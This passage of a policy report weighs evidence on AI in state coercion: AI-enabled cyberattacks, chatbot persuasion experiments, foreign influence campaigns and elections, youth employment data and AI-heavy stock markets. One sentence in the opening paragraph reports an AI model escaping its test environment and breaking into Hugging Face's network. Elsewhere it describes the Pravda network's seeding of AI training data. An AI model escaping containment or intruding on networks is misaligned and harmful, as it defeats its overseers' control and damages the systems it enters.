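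Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that suspected Chinese actors had also reportedly used autonomous hacking against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. The paper gives few details, and Booz Allen is a defence contractor that calls for more American spending on such capabilities. The paper also cites the July break-in at the software company Hugging Face, which an AI model carried out after escaping its test environment. No government had ordered that break-in, but it is better evidence that models can breach a live network than any test on a simulated one.

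On 26 November an attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which took its online services down as a precaution but kept paying pensions and benefits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled the attack. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) points out that he did not describe how. Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI. The government has named no culprit, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, and no demand is known. A state, a gang or a teenager might have carried out the attack, so it is very weak evidence about coercion.

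None of these operations is known to have come with a political demand. More AI espionage need not mean more coercion, because a coercer eventually has to reveal itself and spies want to stay hidden. But espionage could give a state more access to use if it later decided to threaten someone. The NCSC also expects criminals to use more AI, and thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

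### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

So far AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but IBTimes UK reports that these exploited known kinds of weakness and gave attackers no abilities beyond those of ordinary hackers. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Organisations could therefore block many AI attacks with precautions they should already have taken.

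Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Software companies have some advantages in this search because they can examine their own source code and test a product before selling it. One fix can protect every customer, but each customer has to install it, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. The NCSC now wants organisations to install fixes within hours, where days used to be acceptable.

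Power and water companies will find this especially hard. Much of their equipment is decades old, and its designers never meant it to connect to the internet. Engineers may have to interrupt service to update it, or may be unable to update it at all. AI that finds flaws quickly therefore helps a software company more than a water utility, even though the utility is what a coercer would threaten.

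In the invented example above, AI raised A's gains from 2 to 20 networks a month. If B's AI lets it find and close 80% of A's total every month, the total settles at 25, close to the 20 that A had before either side used AI. If B cannot get comparable AI and keeps closing 10% a month, A's total eventually reaches 200. The effect of AI on A's leverage therefore depends heavily on whether B can get defensive tools as good as A's offensive ones and install fixes as fast as those tools suggest them.

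The Zero Energy results give some idea of how much unequal access to AI models could matter. GPT-5.6 Sol, which first reached customers in June, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, succeeded every time. Pass-or-fail scoring exaggerates such differences, because a model that almost finishes gets the same score as one that never starts. AISI also did not test how well either model defends against attacks. A country limited to Sol might still find and fix many of the flaws that Astra would exploit.

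Restricting the best models harms some foreigners more than others. Foreign customers benefit when the companies in Project Glasswing use Mythos to fix their products. The programme does much less for software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system or a local utility's control program. A country leading in AI that wanted to keep the option of attacking such systems abroad could let only its allies scan theirs with the best models.

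This advantage may not last long. Haigh says open-weight models lag the frontier by four to six months, and expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. A country that Washington or Beijing had shut out could then use one to search its own networks for flaws, if it had the compute and the engineers, though anyone who wanted to attack that country could use one too. The newest closed models would presumably be more capable by then, but the country would not need one if the open model found the same flaws.

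The spread of these models also leaves the leading AI state open to attack. The FBI found that ARTEX users mostly chose cheap Chinese models, especially from DeepSeek, even though the program also works with Claude and GPT. A state can therefore run many AI attacks without having the best AI. If the United States threatened another country's power supply, that country might threaten American hospitals or banks in return, and the United States has many of both online. A leading state would need far better defences as well as better attacks to make such threats with little risk to itself.

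Middle powers could protect themselves better by sharing what they find in their networks. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that they are stronger together than apart. If A used the same flaw to enter networks in ten countries, one country that found the flaw could warn the other nine, and A would lose its access to all ten at once.

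## Experiments and election studies on AI persuasion and foreign interference

A state can try to weaken another from within by influencing its voters rather than attacking its power grid. Discussions of this danger often conflate three claims: that AI can change people's minds in an experiment, that states use AI in influence operations (covert or deceptive campaigns to shift opinion or behaviour in another society), and that these operations destabilise politics. There is strong evidence that AI can persuade people who agree to talk to it, and there are many documented operations. There is much less evidence that AI operations have destabilised a country.

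### How well chatbots persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. A model told simply to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, while a model told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

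Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear, added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Developers' later training of a model could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also had a small open-weight model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, which matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations, so the method took more resources than the use of a small model suggests. Even so, a state probably doesn't need a large AI lead to get a persuasive chatbot.

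In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled people. They ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

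| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by seven pence.

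Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes experiments conducted during election campaigns, with over 2,300 Americans in 2024 and with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional campaign advertisements. One supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already knew both candidates well.

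Not all experiments have found that conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The 2025 British experiments, which found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message, had a far larger sample and so could detect differences that a smaller study would miss.

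### Why the most persuasive models make more mistakes

A model told to make as many factual claims as possible also makes more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to rely on information cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people's views by about 16 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. David Rand, a senior author on the British and election studies, suspects that the models run out of accurate information and start making things up.

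Persuasion does not seem to depend on false claims. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether people felt the persuader had lied. An honest developer could therefore make a model more accurate without losing much persuasive power, but a foreign intelligence service would have little reason to do so.

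### From a paid study to an election

All the participants in these studies were paid. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that those in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Outside a study, a voter can close the chat, do something else or hear the other side's reply soon afterwards. Rand calls getting people to engage with a chatbot at all a high bar.

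Suppose, as an illustration, that one voter in a hundred talks to a chatbot, and that it changes the vote of three in every hundred who do. It then changes three votes in every 10,000, or one if two-thirds of the effect fades before polling day. A state can run millions of these conversations cheaply, but it has to find millions of people willing to have them.

The effects fade. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the shift in the election experiments remained after a month. In the 2025 British experiments, the share was between 36% and 42%. When researchers contacted participants in the 2026 experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. A single conversation therefore changes little over a year. Nobody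 yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, which matters more for a model that people use every day.

### Influence operations that used AI

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. French officials exposed it in February 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network published over three million articles a year, although hardly anyone visited the sites. The project suspected that the articles were meant to be picked up by the web crawlers that gather text for AI models, and called this practice "LLM grooming".

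In March 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time, but some of NewsGuard's prompts were leading questions or deliberate attempts to obtain propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), asked four chatbots about similar claims and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, while 8% cited the network. The chatbots cited it mostly when few better sources covered the question. The network can probably fill gaps in what chatbots find, but there is little sign that it has changed their answers about well-reported subjects.

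Documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe a system that profiles people and writes messages to suit each of them, which is closer to what the persuasion experiments tested. They also describe work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy had also collected files on 117 members of the US Congress and over 2,000 other prominent Americans. Researchers at Vanderbilt University, who published an account of the documents in August 2025, found no evidence that GoLaxy had used the system in the United States. The company denied running bot networks or working on elections. The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do, but they are sales material and don't reliably show what it achieved. If the British findings about tailoring are right, the profiles may also add little to the messages' effect.

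AI developers can see how people use their models, and some publish what they find. OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules by October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), though many were scams and other abuses. The company has since described several state-linked operations:

- A user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The model refused, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports.
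- Two groups in China, posing mostly as ordinary people, posted about American data centres raising electricity bills and about US tariffs. Most posts got little or no response, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).
- Operators in Russia promoted a fake research institute whose "sovereignty index" flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 articles sampled from its website were copies of other people's work. ChatGPT wrote only the posts advertising it.

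These reports cover only what OpenAI noticed on its own service. The company also has an interest in blaming foreigners for opposition to data centres, which many Americans dislike for their own reasons. A refusal by OpenAI's models does not stop an operator who can switch to an open-weight model, and OpenAI says Chinese planners already prefer Chinese open-weight models that they run themselves. Most of the known operations used AI to write posts or make pictures faster. The 2026 preprint notes reports that covert operations have also begun to hold two-way conversations, which would be closer to what the experiments tested.

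### The 2026 US midterms

US intelligence concluded that the Kremlin had authorised an online campaign aimed at Americans before the elections of 3 November 2026, according to a New York Times report summarised by Lebanon24. At the time, the activity looked smaller and less coordinated than earlier Russian efforts.

In late October, a Russian group that researchers call Storm-1516 posted two videos, probably made with AI, containing a baseless accusation against a Democratic Senate candidate. According to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), a new account with few followers posted the videos, and 15 suspected bots shared them at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos, which had roughly 857,000 views within a day. The video reached its viewers through these established accounts. The researcher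 Darren Linvill says such groups increasingly pay influencers who already know their audience.

Other operations struggled to reach many people. According to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), the monitoring company Cyabra studied about 274,000 posts on six races and judged about one in nine inauthentic, but real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. Cyabra could not say who ran the fake accounts, so some may have been American. Three China-linked groups on X drew attention mostly from their own circles, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

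American campaigns used far more AI, and did so openly. By the last weekend before the vote, researchers had counted almost 300 AI-generated advertisements, mostly from Republicans, backed by more than $187 million. The Democrat James Talarico won even though one of them depicted him defacing a Bible. Democrats won a landslide that many polls had predicted, so the result gives no sign that foreign operations or AI advertisements decided it. Advertisements can still reduce a candidate's vote without changing who wins, and some foreign operations may be discovered only later.

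### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with single-figure support in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending, and much of his support had grown on TikTok. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence documents about the campaign. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, although it had confirmed the first-round result earlier that week and Romanians abroad were already voting in the runoff.

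The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote, payments of around $381,000 from one TikTok user to people who promoted Georgescu, and more than 85,000 attempted cyber attacks on election systems. This was fairly good evidence of a coordinated and undeclared campaign. The documents suggested that a state was involved and noted similarities to Russian operations elsewhere, but did not publicly prove that Russia was in charge. Russia denied it. The Romanian news site Snoop then reported that tax investigators had traced the money for one influencer campaign to the governing National Liberal Party, which said that others had hijacked its campaign. In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general said investigators had linked part of the online effort to Russian companies.

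The court mentioned the non-transparent use of "artificial intelligence" in its ruling but did not identify any AI-generated material that had changed votes. The declassified documents described coordinated accounts, paid influencers and manipulation of TikTok's recommendations, none of which requires generative AI. TikTok's recommendation system uses machine learning, so this could be called an AI case in a broad sense, but it provides almost no evidence about the effects of a lead in frontier models.

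Nobody has shown how many votes the campaign moved. About 2,700 votes, or three in every 10,000 cast, separated second place from third, so even a tiny effect could have decided who joined Georgescu in the runoff. He led second place by more than 300,000 votes. Many Romanians also had economic grievances and distrusted the governing parties.

The political instability was real, however it began. Protests followed the annulment, the president resigned in February 2025 to avoid an impeachment vote, and officials barred Georgescu from the new election. George Simion, a nationalist who had supported him, won the first round in May with 41% before losing to the centrist Nicușor Dan. US Vice President JD Vance cited the annulment as evidence that European governments feared their own voters. Much of the damage came from cancelling the vote, which convinced many of Georgescu's supporters that the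 state had robbed them. An attacker may therefore be able to destabilise a country without changing many votes if its government overreacts.

### What elections have shown about AI content

Studies of other elections have found little measurable effect. Sam Stockwell's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), for the Alan Turing Institute, identified 16 widely shared cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in that year's British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. He found no evidence that they changed the results, though he saw signs that they damaged trust and harmed the candidates they targeted. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world in 2024 and judged that half were not meant to deceive. They thought many of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI.

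An earlier study of Russian activity suggests why influence operations disappoint. Eady and colleagues (2023) linked a survey of almost 1,500 Americans to the posts that appeared in their Twitter feeds during the 2016 election. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and most of them were already strong Republicans. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. That was before chatbots, but AI does little to get the attention of the people an operation most needs to persuade.

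These studies would miss a slow loss of trust. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher quoted by CNA, thinks this is the bigger threat, because once people know fakes are common they can dismiss genuine evidence too. He may be right, but it would be very hard to separate the effect of foreign AI content on trust in government from the effects of scandals, domestic advertising and ordinary disappointment.

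### How a model's supplier could shape opinion

A state whose companies supply another country's chatbots would already have an audience there. About two in five American voters have received election details through an AI search summary, according to a survey in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026), and one in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. If a similar share of voters elsewhere used a foreign model, its supplier could influence their country's politics through what the model emphasised, left out or refused to discuss. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in the 2026 preprint that when both sides of an argument have equally good AI, power may pass to the company that decides which positions the AI will argue for.

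Chinese models differ from American ones on subjects that matter to the Chinese government. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from both countries 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's models refused to answer 36% and Baidu's 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. In a US government test in September 2025, DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did, though the testers worked for a government competing with China. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the slant is at least partly official policy.

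American models have a slant too, but it looks less like government policy. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked over 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left on many of the questions. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order doesn't cover foreign customers, but a developer that changes its main model to win federal contracts may sell the changed version everywhere.

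A supplier can alter a model's politics quickly. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. People noticed because the change was clumsy, but a slight difference in which facts a model mentioned would be much harder to detect. In a small experiment by Fisher and colleagues (2025), participants shifted towards their model's bias even when that bias conflicted with their own party affiliation.

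Distrust and access to other models can limit this route. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested three-round conversations about economic misconceptions and found that ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. Users can also compare models or retrain open-weight ones. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original censored. A supplier would have the most influence in a country that relied on one closed model and saw no reason to distrust it. No study has yet followed such a country for years to see whether its politics changed.

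### When interference is coercion

None of these operations is known to have included a demand that the target government could meet to end it. Linvill thinks Russia's main concern in the midterms was American support for Ukraine, but trying to turn voters against a policy is different from telling their government to drop it. By Schelling's test, these operations are harm or influence rather than coercion. A slanted model is even further from coercion, because it works best when nobody notices it. If it succeeded completely, B's government would want what A wants, and A would have no need to threaten it.

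Interference becomes coercion when A attaches a demand to it. For instance, A could privately show B's prime minister a forged video and threaten to release it the night before an election unless B repeals its tax on A's technology firms. The threat is believable because A would lose very little by releasing the video. Genuine stolen documents would also work, perhaps better, since journalists could confirm them.

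A's promise to stop is harder to believe, since A can always make another video. Once a forgery is public, A cannot recall the copies or undo the beliefs it has created. B would also struggle to tell whether A had kept its word. In a campaign like the American midterms, where domestic groups spent $187 million on AI advertisements, fakes would keep appearing even if every foreign operator stopped.

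## Labour and market data on economic distress and political unrest

AI could also weaken a society by displacing workers or concentrating income. The resulting strain on household or government finances could destabilise politics, which could give a foreign power leverage. Economists have strong evidence that earlier economic shocks changed how people voted. The evidence that AI has displaced many workers is weaker, and no state is known to have used economic distress caused by AI to win a concession from another.

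### Whether AI is displacing young Americans

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). In July 2025 the gap was 15%.

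This gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people; they did not dismiss more of them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners. But workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and total employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still grew by about 4%.

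Brynjolfsson and colleagues then checked whether something other than AI could explain the gap. The table compares young people's employment growth in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, using firms that appear in the data from 2018. The ranges are calculated from the standard errors.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in growth, in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
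|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap and leaves it statistically uncertain. If something other than AI has hurt graduates' prospects since 2022, the adjustment rightly removes that effect. But AI may do the most harm in jobs that rely on what people learn at college, in which case the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the difference between occupations predates ChatGPT. The three economists' summary of their results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), calls the pattern descriptive, not an estimate of what AI caused.

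Remote work is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn, so firms prefer people with experience. It also affects much the same occupations as AI, such as software development, and the rankings of occupations by exposure to each have a correlation of 0.77. Lambert and Schindler used data on 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they estimated each effect separately, a large difference in exposure to either one (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they estimated the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable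 from zero.

The timing also favours remote work over AI as an explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, writing on its blog Liberty Street Economics, likewise found that unemployment among young graduates rose before AI spread widely.

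These results conflict less than they seem to. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work with Lambert and Schindler's own measure, and most of their gap remained. But they measured how many young people had jobs, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires. Their data also run to mid-2026, whereas Lambert and Schindler's stop in 2025, so AI may have become more important in between. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work prepared junior office jobs for AI by breaking them into digital tasks that a machine could read. Remote work probably explains much of the early decline, and AI may explain some of the widening since.

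Unemployment among recent US college graduates did not spike beyond its usual summer rise in 2026. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the year's graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to compare June, July and August with the same months in earlier years. Graduates' unemployment also didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the result.

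This does not refute the payroll study. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a restaurant still counts as employed, so exposed occupations can hire fewer beginners without any rise in unemployment. The survey also includes few recent graduates in any month, so it could easily miss a small effect.

The shortfall in jobs across the whole white-collar workforce is even harder to attribute to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by two research groups that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would have produced, a shortfall of about 4.5%. The researchers caution that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may account for part of it. In a survey of 1,250 American workers described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), only about 3% said they had lost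 a job because of AI since 2023. That figure would not include people who were never hired.

### Germany, the European Union and Canada

German employment data resemble the American payroll data. ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) found no broad job losses from AI but fewer young entrants in exposed occupations. In those occupations, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 fell 14% between mid-2022 and early 2026, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment rose 1.8%, according to ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026). The decline of about 40,000 is less than 0.1% of German employment.

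In ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026), 29% of personnel managers in Germany said they were not hiring entry-level staff, but only 4% of those gave AI and automation as a reason.

Studies of larger areas find less evidence that AI is reducing youth hiring. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports a finding by the EU agency Eurofound that the share of newly hired young people working in occupations where people actually use AI heavily rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025. In Canada, the monthly hiring rate for young people fell from 4% to 3.3% in occupations with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in those most vulnerable to it, according to Statistics Canada figures in HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring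 decline*. If AI were the main cause, the rate should have fallen further in the most vulnerable occupations.

These studies make it plausible that AI has deprived some young people of their first office job. They do not show distress on a national scale, and the losses are at least as visible in the United States, which leads in AI, as anywhere else. Displacement has therefore given the United States no obvious advantage over other rich countries so far.

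### India's software firms and the Philippines' call centres

Countries that sell office work to foreigners could suffer more from AI than the countries that supply it. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the bank saves money and an American company earns the fee, while all the lost wages are in the Philippines. The argument that AI dominance can destabilise other states depends on this kind of unequal harm.

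India's technology and outsourcing industry employs almost six million people and accounts for about 7% of the country's output. Its largest firm, Tata Consultancy Services, announced about 12,000 job cuts in July 2025, and its workforce shrank from 613,000 in June to 582,000 in December. The firm's chief executive attributed the cuts to a skills mismatch and denied that AI had caused them. Investors were more worried about AI, and in February 2026 an index of Indian software companies fell about 6% in a day after Anthropic released AI tools for legal and other office work. The same month, however, the industry's trade body, Nasscom, estimated that the sector as a whole would add about 135,000 jobs in the year to March.

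The Philippine outsourcing industry had 1.82 million workers in 2024, and its trade association expected about 1.9 million in 2025. A 2025 IMF study estimated that roughly a third of all jobs in the country were highly exposed to AI. It classed about 14% of jobs as both highly exposed and unlikely to benefit from AI assistance, which makes them the most likely to disappear. These are estimates of what AI could do. Employment figures up to early 2026 show slower growth in India and continued growth in the Philippines.

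American clients provide more than half of the export revenue of India's outsourcing industry, so the United States could already put pressure on it without using AI. In September 2025, for example, Senator Bernie Moreno proposed a 25% tax on American companies' payments for outsourced work. If AI took over that work, such a tax would threaten fewer Indian jobs. But India might by then depend on American models, which the United States could threaten to withdraw.

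International organisations expect AI to widen gaps between countries. A 2025 IMF working paper, *The Global Impact of AI*, estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. In December 2025, the UN Development Programme warned of a "next great divergence". Both mainly concern unequal gains. As in the growth models, a poor country could fall further behind without becoming poorer than it is now.

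### Effects on household and government income

Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9% less than those who graduated in better times, and took about ten years to catch up. If AI keeps young people out of skilled work for longer than a recession does, their losses could last longer too. There is little sign of lower pay so far, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted employment much more than base pay.

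AI may also shift income from workers to owners. The labour share of American business income fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. But the share had been falling for decades, and nobody has established how much AI contributed to the decline.

Such a shift would affect government budgets because most countries tax wages more heavily than profits. In an invented example, country B has an output of 100, of which 60 is wages taxed at 30% and 40 is profits taxed at 15%, so its government collects 24. If AI moves 10 from wages to the profits of B's own firms, revenue falls to 22.5. If that 10 goes instead to an AI company in country A that pays no tax in B, revenue falls to 21. B's loss doubles because part of its tax base has moved abroad, where A may collect the revenue instead.

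A digital services tax would let B recover some of this money, but A might use threats to stop it, as the United States did with Canada. There is no good evidence yet that AI has damaged any country's public finances.

### How earlier shocks changed votes

Economists can use past shocks to study how economic harm affects politics. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi (2020) compared American areas that faced different amounts of Chinese competition because they had specialised in different industries. Since an area's imports might also rise because local demand had changed, they predicted its exposure from Chinese exports to other rich countries. Areas with greater exposure became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress and moved towards the Republican candidate in presidential elections. Exposed areas with a white majority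 became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those with a minority population in the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats.

In a related note, the four economists calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much and nothing else had changed, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016, making her president. They call their overall evidence strong but not definitive.

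Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied industrial robots and political views in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which jobs each person would probably have held, given their age, sex, education and region's earlier mix of occupations, because robots might already have changed the person's actual job by the time of the survey. To measure vulnerability to automation, they combined this estimate with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly the country was adopting robots. People who were more vulnerable by this measure were more likely to support the radical right and were less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

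Cuts to public spending can have similar effects. Thiemo Fetzer (2019) found that Britons more exposed to welfare cuts after 2010 became more likely to support leaving the European Union, and argued that Remain might have won the 2016 referendum without those cuts. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth studied unrest in 25 European countries from 1919 to 2008 and found that spending cuts made riots, demonstrations and general strikes more common.

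AI might not have the same effects as imports and robots. Many middle-aged factory workers lost their jobs to those in particular towns, where shops and house prices suffered too. AI seems to be affecting young people looking for office jobs, who mostly live in large cities, vote less often and may blame other parties. The scale also differs, since economists estimate that the United States lost at least two million jobs to Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011. These studies are good evidence that large, visible job losses change politics, but much weaker evidence about the effects of fewer job advertisements for graduates.

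Instability could also make a government harder to coerce. Voters who have lost work to foreign competition may elect nationalists, and a nationalist leader has more to lose at home by giving in to another state. The coercing state would benefit if the new government sympathised with it, but cannot rely on this.

### The American backlash against data centres

AI has already caused political trouble in the leading state. Opposition to data centres was a potent issue in the November 2026 midterms, in which Democrats took control of Congress, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). Local opponents have blocked so many permits that construction is now delayed. Technology companies have responded by promising to accept fewer public subsidies, be less secretive and pay more to the communities that host data centres.

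Power bills are one reason for the anger. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is high. Its independent monitor calculated that data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the auction for 2025–26, and customers eventually pay much of that. Elsewhere, extra demand can lower bills by spreading a grid's fixed costs over more sales. Researchers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024 electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster. Gas prices and ageing power lines can also raise bills, so data centres are sometimes blamed for increases they did not cause.

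A change of control in Congress is ordinary democratic politics, not instability, and no one has shown how many seats the backlash against data centres decided. The backlash matters more for its possible effect on the American lead in AI. Trump wants to penalise companies that build data centres abroad, while his voters are making it harder to build them at home. If both continue, American developers will have less compute than they want.

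Foreign governments can try to exploit this anger. The posts about electricity bills that OpenAI traced to China are probably the closest known case of a foreign power using AI's economic effects to stir up another country's politics.

### Stock markets that depend on AI companies

A sudden fall in share prices could cause distress much faster than automation. By late 2025 the ten largest companies accounted for about 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms, and most of them were investing heavily in AI. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the IMF, estimated that a crash on the scale of the one in 2000 would cost American households over $20 trillion, about 70% of annual US output, and foreign investors over $15 trillion, about 20% of the rest of the world's annual output.

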